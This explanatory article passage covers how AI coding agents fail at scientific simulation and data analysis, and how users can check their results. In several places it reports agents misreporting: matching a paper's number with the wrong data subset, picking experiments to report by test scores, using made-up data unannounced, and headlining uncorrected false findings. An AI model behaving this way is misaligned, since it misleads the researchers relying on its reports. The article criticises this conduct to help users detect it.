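These models date from early 2026 or before. In *MDGYM*, Kumar, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer ones on 200 simulations of atoms and molecules. Each task specifies the physical model and supplies the starting files, and the agent has to set up and run the simulation, then calculate quantities such as a density or a diffusion rate. The study covered two proprietary models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and two that anyone can download, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each in three agent programs. The best combination, Opus 4.8 in a program called OpenHands, solved 69% of the easy problems,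 30% of the medium ones and 30% of the hard ones. Five students who work in the field simulated 50 of the systems between them, and all 95 of their values agreed with the reference answers, so the tasks are clear enough for people with training.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each answered 90% of the multiple-choice questions about the same problems correctly, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain their scores. The time limit, which allowed about three attempts at each simulation, probably lowered their scores somewhat. But 38% of GPT-5.5's failures and 22% of Opus 4.8's came from runs that gave no error message, compared with 6% for DeepSeek and 1% for Qwen. The weaker models mostly failed earlier, with an error message. If this pattern holds, better models will fail less often, but their failures will be harder for users to notice.

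Some errors arise after the simulation has finished. Kumar and colleagues gave two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, correct simulation output for 50 problems and asked them only to calculate the final quantities. Each model got 72% of the problems right.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, built a test called AutoMat from 85 claims in ten papers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reproduced 53% of them, the best of five setups, and Codex with GPT-5.4 reproduced 23%. When given the original code, trained models or data, the setups succeeded on 37% to 71% of claims. When they had to reconstruct the procedure from the paper's text, all except Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had success rates near zero.

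Most of these failures were incomplete procedures, which a careful reader of the agent's log could spot. In a much more deceptive one, the agent matched the published number almost exactly but used a different subset of the data, so the match didn't support the paper's claim. The percentages are approximate because another AI agent did the grading, and its scores were within one point out of five of experts' scores on 80% of a sample.

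### Why the newest models can score 98% or 23%

By October 2026, the best agents could do difficult physics calculations almost without error. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

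Some of these problems require simulation. One is to find the width of the patterns that form in a fluid as it flows over a flat plate, and the expected solution involves solving the equations of fluid flow numerically in three dimensions. The low scores in the older tests can't mean that agents are unable to write a correct solver.

A month later, You, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierPhysics*, published results for the same model on 56 tasks that 42 physicists had based on their own research. The agent receives a short brief, like one that a supervisor might give at the start of a project. It then has to find the literature, choose a method, produce numerical results and write a paper. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had the two best scores in both tests, each at its highest reasoning setting:

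| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval, right answer | 98% | 92% |
| FrontierPhysics, numerical results right | 39% | 46% |
| FrontierPhysics, numerical results and paper both acceptable | 23% | 27% |

Each problem in TheoPhysEval already specifies the system, the quantity to calculate and most of the approximations, so it has one answer, which any sound method will reach. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists get to this stage late in a project, after they have built a theory, picked a question and turned it into a calculation. In FrontierPhysics, the agent makes many of these choices itself. Reviewers removed anything from the briefs that a competent researcher should know or be able to work out. A newcomer's request lacks the same information because the newcomer doesn't have it.

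You et al. and the physicists who had set the tasks reviewed 168 of GPT-6 Astra's runs at a slightly lower reasoning setting. They attributed 48% of the failures to insufficiently rigorous reasoning and 34% to poor physical judgement, such as adjusting the wrong part of a model while debugging. Wrong calculations and gaps in knowledge were less common. A typical failure of rigour was a circular check, in which the agent tests its result with a method that rests on the same wrong assumption. In the neuron example, a circular check would be writing a second program with the same reversed leak and finding that the two programs agree.

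The openness of the tasks probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Every FrontierPhysics project had taken its original researchers at least two weeks, so the agent also had many more steps to get wrong. Scores are also rising quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, passed only 7% of the runs.

For a user without expertise, the 98% applies once a question has been turned into a specific calculation. A current agent will almost certainly give the right answer to "What is this neuron's voltage after 10 milliseconds with an input of 5 millivolts?" But for "Does this piece of brain tell two smells apart?", somebody must first choose the neurons, inputs and measure of difference that would answer the question.

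### The grid-refinement test

A user who knows little about the field can still test for one kind of error, a grid or time step that is too coarse. The previous section described tightening a numerical setting until the answer stops changing. The grid-refinement test also checks whether the changes shrink at the expected rate and estimates the remaining error.

The agent runs the same simulation on three grids, each finer than the last by the same ratio r, which is usually 2. Call the results f3 on the coarsest grid, f2 on the middle one and f1 on the finest. If the grid is fine enough, the error is close to C × hᵖ, where h is the spacing, C is a constant and p is the order of the method. An order of 1 means that halving the spacing halves the error, and an order of 2 means that it cuts the error to a quarter. The exact answer and C are unknown, but both cancel out, because f3 − f2 is then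 rᵖ times as large as f2 − f1. This gives the observed order:

p = ln[(f3 − f2)/(f2 − f1)] / ln r

The user compares this with the order given in the method's documentation. If the two roughly agree, the error remaining in f1 is about (f2 − f1)/(rᵖ − 1).

Take a chemical that soaks into a material and reacts away in a layer 0.3 millimetres deep, as in the two MooseBench files. If its concentration at the surface is 1, the total amount under each unit of surface is exactly 0.3. A standard method of order 2 gives √(0.3² + h²/4) on a grid with spacing h:

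| Grid spacings (millimetres) | f3 | f2 | f1 | Observed order p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 and 1 | 2.0224 | 1.0440 | 0.5831 | 1.09 |
| 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 | 0.31623 | 0.30414 | 0.30104 | 1.96 |

On the coarse grids the observed order is 1.09 instead of 2, so the user knows not to trust the result. The result on the finest of these grids is almost twice the true value. On the fine grids the order is close to 2. The estimated error left in f1 is 0.0031/2.9, or about 0.0011, and subtracting it from f1 gives 0.29997.

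The finest run of a three-dimensional simulation can take a lot of computing time, because halving the grid spacing produces eight times as many cells and often requires shorter time steps. If the simulation has random inputs, as in the example project, all three runs need the same ones, or chance differences will hide the effect of the step size. Spike counts change only in whole numbers, so an average voltage is a better quantity to test. If the two differences have opposite signs, the formula is undefined, which usually means that the grids are too coarse or the results too noisy. Asking the agent for the three results is useful because "the simulation converged" in a report may only mean that the solver finished.

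A wrong equation passes the test easily. The fly-brain model's recipe for moving the clock forward has order 1. Here is how far the neuron's voltage has risen above rest after 10 milliseconds, with an input of 5 millivolts and either the correct leak or the reversed one:

| Equation | Step 0.4 ms (f3) | Step 0.2 ms (f2) | Step 0.1 ms (f1) | Observed order p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct leak | 1.98268 | 1.97497 | 1.97115 | 1.01 |
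| Reversed leak | 3.20303 | 3.22316 | 3.23334 | 0.98 |

Both rows converge at the expected order, but the first approaches the correct value, 1.97 millivolts, while the second approaches 3.24, which is wrong. A finer step only brings the program closer to the exact solution of the equation in the code, whether or not that is the intended equation. To find the reversed leak, someone has to compare the code with the intended equation term by term or test a case with a known answer, for example by checking whether the voltage settles at −47 millivolts.

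## Results compared with a weak baseline or none

A simulation can solve the intended equations accurately and still not support the claim in its report. In the example project, the agent reports that a piece of fly brain tells two smells apart, and the user naturally credits the wiring. An accuracy figure alone can't show that the wiring is responsible. The user also needs the figure for the same simulation pipeline with different wiring, because if accuracy stays the same, the wiring doesn't explain it.

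The agent compared its result only with guessing, which tests whether the runs for the two smells differ at all. Other claims need other comparisons:

| Comparison | In the example project | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial baseline, the simplest method that could do the job | Identify the smell from the input signals, with no simulated brain | The simulated circuit contributes something |
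| Null model | The same neurons with shuffled connections | The wiring is responsible |
| Best existing method | The best published model of how flies tell smells apart | The new model is an improvement |
| Real measurement | Recordings from flies exposed to the two smells | Real flies work like this |

A result can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. A circuit might easily beat its shuffled versions without resembling a fly, or it might match recordings from flies no better than a shuffled circuit does.

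### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

A simulated animal's realistic behaviour is easy to mistake for evidence about its neural wiring. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* with a deliberately absurd model that joined a simulated fly body to the connectome, or neural wiring map, of the worm *C. elegans*. They posted the paper about two weeks after Eon Systems announced its "uploaded" fly, and the journal eLife published it with three reviews in August.

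The worm has 302 neurons. In the simulated fly body, 148 sensors reported the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles were changing. The team fed a random mixture of these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, ignoring what each neuron senses in a worm. An artificial neural network called the decoder turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The team left the worm's connections unchanged and trained only the decoder. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a network by trial and error to raise a score. The score depended on how closely the simulated legs followed recordings of real flies walking.

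The simulated fly walked realistically, with the right joint movements and coordination between legs, although its simulated neurons were those of a worm. Worms have no legs, and they have fewer motor neurons in total than a fly uses for its legs alone. The activity of the worm neurons rose and fell in a regular cycle as the fly stepped, which could have looked like a discovery about how the network controls walking. Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm to signals returning from the moving legs.

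If a worm's connectome can produce realistic walking after this kind of training, realistic walking is very weak evidence for a fly's connectome in a model trained the same way. The eLife editors called the evidence for this basic point solid.

The study doesn't rule out that the worm's wiring contributed. Brunton and colleagues write that a randomly connected network would have done equally well, but they didn't test one. One reviewer asked them to replace the worm network with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system. Two others pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. Running the worm network without the signals from the legs would help show whether it did. One of these two reviewers also suspected that walking is an easy case because so many circuits can produce a rhythm, and that visual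 navigation would be harder.

The sphinx is also not a direct test of Eon's fly, in which a few hand-picked neurons steered controllers that could already walk. A trivial baseline is more relevant. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique published soon after the announcement, proposes replacing the connectome with a short script that grooms if there is dust, feeds if there is sugar, and otherwise walks forward. It argues that the video would look much the same. Nobody seems to have run this exact script, but the critique also cites an earlier video of the same body model doing a similar task without a connectome.

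Eon has conceded much of this. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the published brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, had posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and later argued that uploading comes in degrees. In its technical account, the company had already warned readers not to take the result as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

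Eon Systems defends its use of so few neurons by comparing them to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict much of the car's movement without simulating the engine. This is a fair argument for the method, but a car follows its controls whoever is driving, so its route is little evidence about the driver, and the simulated movements are likewise little evidence for Shiu's brain model. In the original paper, shuffling the model's connection strengths almost always abolished its response to sugar, which is better evidence for it.

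### What different shuffles test

A null model has to remove the supposed cause and keep everything else. A connectome can be shuffled in more than one way. The crudest method keeps only the number of neurons and connections and joins neurons at random. A more careful method picks two connections, say from neuron A to B and from C to D, and swaps their ends so that A connects to D and C to B. After many swaps, every neuron keeps its original number of inputs and outputs but has different partners.

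Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, ran both kinds of shuffle. They turned the fly connectome into a network that controls a simulated fly body, and trained it alongside the two shuffled versions and an ordinary neural network with no biological wiring. The table gives the average error in the direction the fly was facing, in degrees:

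| Network | Walking straight, 2 cm a second | Turning sharply, 3 cm a second |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Partners swapped | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Connected at random | 12.1 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary neural network | 6.8 | 13.9 |

In the sharp turn, most of the difference between the random network and the connectome disappears once each neuron has the same number of connections as in the connectome. The remaining gap, between 13.6 and 8.3 degrees, is the evidence that it matters which neurons connect to which. If the researchers had compared the connectome only with the random network, they would have greatly overestimated how much this matters.

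The comparison networks had connections of equal strength, whereas the fly network's were weighted by synapse count, which could have given it an unfair advantage. Jin and colleagues report that the fly wiring still performed better when its connections had equal strengths too.

This result is good evidence that the fly's wiring helps a network learn to steer this body. It doesn't show that walking requires the wiring, since the network with swapped partners also walked. All the networks began by imitating an existing controller, which was an ordinary neural network. Training also adjusted the properties of every neuron, so the result doesn't show that a real fly's neurons steer its body the same way.

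One of the sphinx's reviewers wrote that much, if not most, of the research that models brains and behaviour together lacks controls of this kind. An agent that follows the field's published examples could therefore leave them out too.

### Weak baselines chosen by experts

Some of the clearest evidence that experts make this mistake comes from fluid dynamics, before coding agents were in wide use. Many researchers had trained neural networks, hoping to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems faster than standard solvers could. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every paper up to April 2023 that compared the two on speed. They found 82, of which 76 reported that the neural network was faster. They judged that 60 of these 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline and 14 had made a fair comparison,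 with 2 doubtful cases.

The first of their two rules is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver can also run faster by being less accurate. For example, making a two-dimensional grid eight times coarser in each direction leaves 1/64 of the cells. If the time steps can also be eight times longer, the solver does 1/512 of the work. Someone who ignored the loss of accuracy could conclude that the coarse run used a method about 500 times faster, although both runs used the same solver.

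The second rule is to compare with an efficient method for the equation being solved. Standard methods can differ in speed by a factor of hundreds or more, so beating a slow one is little evidence that a new method is fast.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the neural network did worse in seven. A reported thousandfold speedup fell to sevenfold. Another method, which had seemed 12 times faster than the standard solver, turned out to be 35 to 500 times slower.

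They partly blame machine-learning researchers' lack of expertise in numerical methods, but add that even specialists struggle to predict which solver will be fastest on a given equation. A newcomer who asks an agent for "a standard method to compare with" is unlikely to notice if the agent picks a slow one.

Reading the literature may not help either, because researchers rarely draw attention to an unfavourable comparison. About 80% of the 76 papers mentioned the network's efficiency in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim also sampled 60 papers on a technique that its users knew to be slower than standard solvers, and only 8% of those mentioned its efficiency in the abstract.

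The survey covers one field, and its two authors graded the papers themselves. McGreivy, in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, adds that a team at Google Research independently reached similar conclusions. McGreivy began as an optimist who hoped to speed up plasma simulations, and became suspicious when the published advantages kept disappearing in comparisons with better solvers.

### A drug search run by Claude Code

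A comparison can also mislead when the agent chooses the cases that a method has to tell apart. Chemists looking for a drug often start with virtual screening. A program fits each molecule in a large library into the structure of a protein, which chemists call docking, and ranks the molecules by how well they seem to bind. To test the method, researchers mix known binders with decoys, which are molecules that probably don't bind, and see whether the binders rise to the top. They measure this with the enrichment factor:

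EF at x% = (share of binders in the top x% of the ranking) / (share of binders in the whole library)

A random ranking has an enrichment factor (EF) of about 1. Suppose a library has 1,000 binders and 10,000 decoys, so 9.1% of its molecules are binders. If 20 of the top 110 molecules (the top 1%) are binders, their share is 18.2%, twice their share of the whole library, so the EF at 1% is 2. The highest possible value is 11, when all 110 are binders.

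Easy decoys can produce that perfect score. Suppose 300 of the binders weigh more than 500 daltons (the usual unit of molecular weight) and none of the decoys do. Ranking the library from heaviest to lightest then fills the top 110 places with binders, even though this uses no information about the protein.

Something similar happened with DUD-E, a widely used collection of binders and decoys. According to *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance* (2019), all its molecules above 500 daltons were binders. *Predicting or Pretending* (2020) reports that a program given only six properties of each molecule, and no information about the protein, reached an average EF of 22.2 at 1%. A score that high is possible because DUD-E has more decoys per binder than the example above. The average fell to 5.1 after the researchers removed the heaviest binders along with their decoys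 and tested the program on kinds of protein it had not trained on. Decoys can also make a good method look worse than it is, because some of them may really bind, as *Decoys Selection in Benchmarking Datasets* (2018) notes.

In *Skill-File-Guided Virtual Screening*, Gani (2026) had Claude Code build and run a test of this kind on FPR2, a receptor protein. The agent collected 1,000 known binders and 9,829 decoys. It matched the decoys to the binders on five properties, including weight to within 25 daltons, so ranking the molecules by weight would have done very little to separate the two groups. The groups could still have differed in charge and some structural features.

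The agent screened the library once with its tools' default settings and once with a file of about 200 lines of expert advice. These are the results for Uni-Dock, a docking program that scores molecules using physics:

| Measure | Default | Expert-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random binder ranks above a random decoy | 0.701 | 0.733 |
| EF at 1% | 2.67 | 1.23 |
| EF at 0.5% | 3.33 | 0.00 |

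The expert advice seems to have improved the ranking overall but worsened the top of it, which is the part a chemist would test in the laboratory. The abstract of an earlier version, *Physics beats diffusion*, reported the overall improvement but not the drop at the top.

The drop is hard to interpret because the two runs didn't rank the same molecules. Following the expert file, the agent filtered out molecules with troublesome chemistry, which removed 427 of the binders and more than half of the library. In the default run, crashes and failed conversions removed 400 binders. Binders made up 6.3% of the molecules scored in the default run and 11.7% in the guided one, and the enrichment factor is calculated by dividing by that share.

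The top 1% contained 16 binders among about 95 molecules (17%) in the default run and 7 among about 49 (14%) in the guided run, as calculated from the published figures. A chemist would therefore have had nearly the same success rate with either list. The guided run had no binders in its top 0.5%, but that was only about 24 molecules, and a random ranking would also put none there about one time in 20.

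Uni-Dock also failed a positive control, a molecule whose position in the receptor is known. Under both protocols it placed the molecule more than 5 ångströms from that position, when the usual limit is 2. Gani, who works in pharmaceutical chemistry, reports this failure and the unequal sets of binders, and warns that the study covers one protein with one run per protocol. A newcomer given only the first row of the table would probably conclude that the expert advice had worked.

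### Shuffling the wiring in the example project

In the example project, the agent chose ten neurons for each smell to activate. If the two groups don't overlap, a one-line program can identify the smell every time by checking which group is active. In that case, a circuit whose output lets a classifier reach 99% accuracy has only passed on a difference that the agent put into the input, and one that allows 65% has lost much of that difference. A circuit can't add information about the smell that its input lacks, but it can make existing information easier for a simple classifier to use.

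To test the wiring, the agent should swap connections as Jin and colleagues did, so that each neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs. The smells, the random variations in the input and the classifier stay the same, and the agent again trains 20 variants and reports the best. It repeats this for 100 different shuffles, since a single one could be unusually good or bad. Some possible results:

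| Real wiring | 100 shuffled versions | Input alone | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97–100% | 100% | No evidence that the wiring matters |
| 99% | 60–75% | 100% | The real wiring preserves the difference unusually well |
| 65% | 58–72% | 100% | The circuit blurs the smells, and so do shuffled ones |

A standard estimate of how often shuffling alone would score at least as well as the real wiring is (b + 1)/(N + 1), where N is the number of shuffled versions and b is the number that scored at least that well. In the second row, none of the 100 shuffled versions reaches 99%, so the estimate is 1/101, or about 1%.

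For a fair comparison, the agent also has to tune the synaptic strength of every shuffled circuit by the same rule it used for the real one. Suppose an output neuron fires when it receives more than 7 millivolts, and the agent strengthened the real circuit's synapses until the neuron received 7.5. After a shuffle, the neuron might receive 6.5 millivolts and stay silent, so the wiring would seem essential. But if the agent made the shuffled circuit's synapses 10% stronger, the neuron would receive 7.15 millivolts and fire.

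With 200 runs for each shuffled circuit, the test takes 20,000 short runs of a 200-neuron model, which a laptop can probably finish within hours. The user can ask for the test in one sentence, but first has to know that 99% accuracy needs a comparison.

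## Classifiers that find patterns in noise

The shuffled-wiring test compares accuracy figures, but an accuracy figure can itself be an artefact. It usually comes from a classifier, which is a natural last step in an agent's simulation pipeline. Each run of the example project produces 200 firing rates, and the user wants a yes-or-no answer. To compare the smells directly, the agent would have to know which neurons should respond differently. A classifier learns this from the data, takes a few lines of code, and gives a percentage that anyone can compare with guessing.

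A classifier also picks up chance differences. For example, if a bug in the agent's script gives both smells the same input, the firing rates contain no information about the smell. Any classifier will then average 50% accuracy on new runs, but the agent could still report 65% or more.

### More firing rates than runs

A linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, multiplies each firing rate by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it outputs "smell A", and otherwise "smell B". During training, the program searches for weights that give the correct outputs.

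Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, studied how many patterns such a classifier can separate. With p runs and N weights, the number of labellings that some set of weights gets entirely right is:

C(p, N) = 2 × Σ (p − 1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to N − 1

Orhan (2014) derives this in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one run at a time. For some labellings of the old runs, the boundary between the two smells can pass through the new run and still separate the old ones. A tiny shift then puts the new run on either side, so one old labelling becomes two. Every other labelling stays one. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one weight, so C(p, N − 1) labellings become two, which gives C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1). Repeating this step gives the formula. For example, a linear classifier with three weights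 can reproduce all 8 labellings of three runs but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four.

The example project has 160 training runs and 200 weights, so the sum includes every possible term and the count is 2¹⁶⁰, the number of possible labellings. The classifier could label every training run correctly even if the labels were coin tosses, so 100% accuracy on the training runs is not evidence of a real pattern.

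The formula assumes that the runs are in general position, which means roughly that no run's firing rates are a weighted mixture of other runs'. Neurons that never fire, or that always fire together, don't count as separate rates. Even so, the agent would need to lose most of its 200 rates before the problem went away:

| Firing rates that vary independently | Labellings of 160 runs that a linear classifier can reproduce |
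|---|---|
| 60 | less than 0.1% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 100 | more than 99.9% |
| 160 or more | 100% |

The agent in the example project avoided this mistake by testing its classifiers on 40 other runs.

### The best of 20 guesses

With the bug, each of the agent's 20 variants is guessing on those 40 test runs. The chance that a guessing variant gets exactly k right is (40 choose k)/2⁴⁰. Summing this for k from 26 to 40 gives 0.040, so a single variant reaches 65% about 4% of the time. If the agent had tried only one variant, 65% would be moderately good evidence of a difference.

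The chance that one guesser scores below 65% is 0.960, so the chance that 20 independent guessers all do is 0.960²⁰, or about 0.44. At least one reaches 65% about 56% of the time. The best of the 20 scores about 65% on average, so the example project's result is what the user should expect when there is no real pattern to find.

The variants learn from the same runs, so they usually make many of the same mistakes, which lowers the chance below 56%. If all 20 always gave the same answers, the chance would be 4%. If they fell into five independent groups whose members always agreed, it would be about 19%. The chance is probably near 4% for twenty settings of one method and nearer 56% for twenty methods that each look at different neurons. The user can't work it out from the number of variants alone.

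The same arithmetic applies when an agent looks for correlations instead of training classifiers. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski gave Claude Code random data on 100 simulated people, with five demographic characteristics and six measures of behaviour, and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. Claude reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities, with a graph and a p-value of 0.019. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect.)

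When Kucharski asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many comparisons Claude had made, Claude withdrew the finding. Claude had run about 25 tests, and multiplying the p-value by 25, a standard correction for multiple tests, gave 0.475. In 25 independent tests on random data, at least one p-value falls below 0.05 about 72% of the time.

A fresh session on the same data then found that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001, and suggested reasons for the difference. This finding would still have been significant after the correction that removed the first one, since multiplying its p-value by 25 gives 0.0025. Either the data contained an unusual coincidence, the test was wrong for the data, or the second session had searched much more widely. This was an informal trial with one data set and two sessions, but it shows that asking how many comparisons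 were made won't catch every false finding.

### Test data that leaks into training

Leakage means that information about the test data reaches the classifier during training or selection. Picking the best of 20 variants by their test scores is a mild case. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025), which describes a tool that finds leakage in code, calls this multi-test leakage.

Choosing features before splitting the data can do more damage. Suppose the agent decides that 200 firing rates are too many and keeps the ten that differ most between the smells across all 200 runs. With the bug, all the differences are due to chance, but the ten largest will average about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much a rate varies from run to run). The 40 test runs were included when the agent chose these rates, so they show the same differences. Adding up ten independent rates makes the gap √10 times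 larger relative to the scatter, or about 1.05 standard deviations. A cut-off halfway between two bell curves that far apart labels about 70% of cases correctly.

The classifier would therefore score about 70% on the test runs and 50% on new ones. *LeakageDetector 2.0* fixes this by moving the data split above the feature selection in the code. The agent then chooses its ten neurons using only the 160 training runs, and the test score drops to about 50%.

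Another kind of leakage comes from cutting runs into pieces. Suppose the agent cuts each run into ten time windows to get more examples, then randomly assigns 1,600 of the 2,000 windows to training and 400 to testing. Almost every test window will have other windows from its own run in the training data (the chance that it has none is about one in two million). Because the agent varied the input randomly from run to run, windows from the same run tend to look alike. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training window could score close to 100% by recognising runs, without learning anything about smells.

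Scientists made these mistakes long before they had coding agents. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) surveyed the literature and found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review on the list found that 48 of 71 clinical epidemiology papers had selected features using the test data. The list includes only reviews that found errors, so it doesn't show how common these errors are in science as a whole.

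Kapoor and Narayanan also corrected the leakage in prominent papers that predicted civil wars. The complex models then did not perform substantially better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. Nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers.

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a popular data set about phone customers who cancel, describes the same problem with a technique that balances data by inventing examples similar to the real ones. If researchers use the technique before they split the data into training and test sets, near-copies end up in both. Earlier studies had shown this with data on births and on credit-card fraud.

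The evidence on how often AI-written code leaks is thin and mixed. *ML2B* (2025) checked 2,520 programs that language models had written for prediction tasks and found potential leakage in about 4% after removing false alarms. The required format kept training and prediction in separate functions, which probably prevented some errors. *SemPipes* (2026) reports that several agent-written programs combined the training and test data before preprocessing. This is common in code from Kaggle, a site for prediction contests, where the aim is to do well on one fixed test set. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) argues that language models use the test set too freely because most of the examples they learned from do. It proposes software that blocks leaky steps, which would help users who can't recognise them.

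### Attempts that never reach the report

An agent can also get a false positive by repeating the simulation. Suppose it simulates 200 new runs and repeats the analysis whenever the best of its 20 variants falls short of 65%. If the variants are independent, the chance of reaching 65% is 56% with one set of runs, 81% with two and 92% with three. The agent could then truthfully report 65% accuracy on 200 runs without mentioning the earlier sets.

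A subtler version is to keep the old runs, add more, and stop as soon as the result looks significant. If a standard test has a 5% false positive rate, checking after each of five equal batches raises that rate to about 14%. Each new attempt takes a human researcher some effort, but an agent can make one in minutes and may not mention it.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for such habits in two open-source systems that automate whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Neither system trained on the test data, but both used test results to choose which experiments to report, favouring those that did well on the test even when their training or validation results were weak. Both also sometimes used only part of the supplied data, or made up their own, without saying so in the paper. A language model that audited only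 the finished papers for such problems was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time.

Newer agents usually mention their searches, but often not where a reader will look first. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 trials of a job-support programme that had no effect on anything, each with 2,000 participants. They gave the data to four recent models and asked for a "compelling, defensible finding", which puts some pressure on the agent to find one. The agents ran ordinary regressions instead of classifiers and could choose the outcome, the participants to include and the other variables.

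| Model | Reports led by a significant finding | Tests the agent said it ran (median) | Corrected for the number of tests | Corrected p-value in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 378 | 96% | 10% |

The last three columns cover only the reports with a significant finding, and all of those findings were false. The agents nearly always recognized the problem, and three of the four models corrected the p-value for almost every finding somewhere in the report. But the single headline p-value that an agent returned was never the corrected one. The Claude models were more likely to say in the report's opening that the finding failed, for example because chance could explain it. Sonnet did so in 65% of its reports and Opus in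 54%, compared with 18% for Sol and 1% for Luna.

The same model can behave differently on another task. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from a famous study of minimum wages and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with that finding in 97% of runs, and its choice of analysis didn't depend on the result. A user therefore can't assume either that an agent will search for statistically significant results or that it won't.

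Asking the agent how many tests it ran and correcting for that number isn't a full solution either. GPT-6.1-Sol reported between 6 and 194 tests on different random subsets of the minimum-wage data. The count also leaves out tests the agent would have run if the data had looked different.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures what a pipeline reports when there is nothing to find, without anyone having to count tests. In the example project, the agent keeps the 200 sets of firing rates but randomly reassigns the labels "smell A" and "smell B" among them. This destroys any link between label and firing. The agent repeats the analysis, notes the accuracy, and does this m times with new shuffles. If b of the shuffled analyses score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is:

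p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) derives this formula, which is the same as the one for shuffled wiring. If the labels mean nothing, the real result is one more random result, so it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that b or fewer shuffled results match or beat it is therefore (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Many programs calculate b/m instead, which gives an impossible p-value of zero if no shuffle does as well. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene mattered. No correction for multiple tests could remove them, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

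The agent has to repeat every step that used the labels, including the choice of neurons and the choice among variants. A common shortcut is to keep these choices and repeat only the final training and testing. Here is what each approach would typically give with 999 shuffles and the bug in place, if the variants are independent:

| Reported result | Repeating only the last step | Repeating the whole pipeline |
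|---|---|---|
| 65%, the best of 20 variants | 40 shuffles reach it, p = 0.041 | 560 shuffles reach it, p = 0.561 |
| 70%, with ten neurons chosen before the split | 8 shuffles reach it, p = 0.009 | roughly half reach it, p is about 0.5 |

The shortcut makes both false findings look significant because the agent searched through the 20 variants with the real labels but not with the shuffled ones. When the agent repeats the whole pipeline with shuffled labels, the search no longer gives the real result an advantage. The full test also accounts for correlation between the variants, since the shuffled analyses use the same 20.

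Phipson and Smyth point out that the test assumes independent observations, so the agent must shuffle the labels of whole runs. If it shuffles the labels of single windows, two windows from the same run can get different labels, and recognising the run no longer helps the classifier. Accuracy on the shuffled labels then falls to about 50%, which makes the higher accuracy produced by the leak look like a discovery.

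*When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three findings from Kosmos, an autonomous AI research system, by comparing the genes Kosmos had picked with random sets of the same size. One finding was well supported, one was plausible but unproven, and one was false. The researchers warned that random sets are an imperfect comparison because genes in the same pathway depend on each other.

Even a sound permutation test shows only that the runs for the two smells differ, and the agent may have built that difference into the input. The test also covers only the choices in the script. If the agent looked at the results, dropped some neurons and then wrote the final version, every shuffle will use the neurons that suited the real labels. Rerunning the agent on shuffled data also tests those choices. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 real data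 sets, each with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5.2-Codex analysed each data set 100 times unshuffled and 100 times with every column shuffled, with small changes to the wording or the columns. Each time it gave a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

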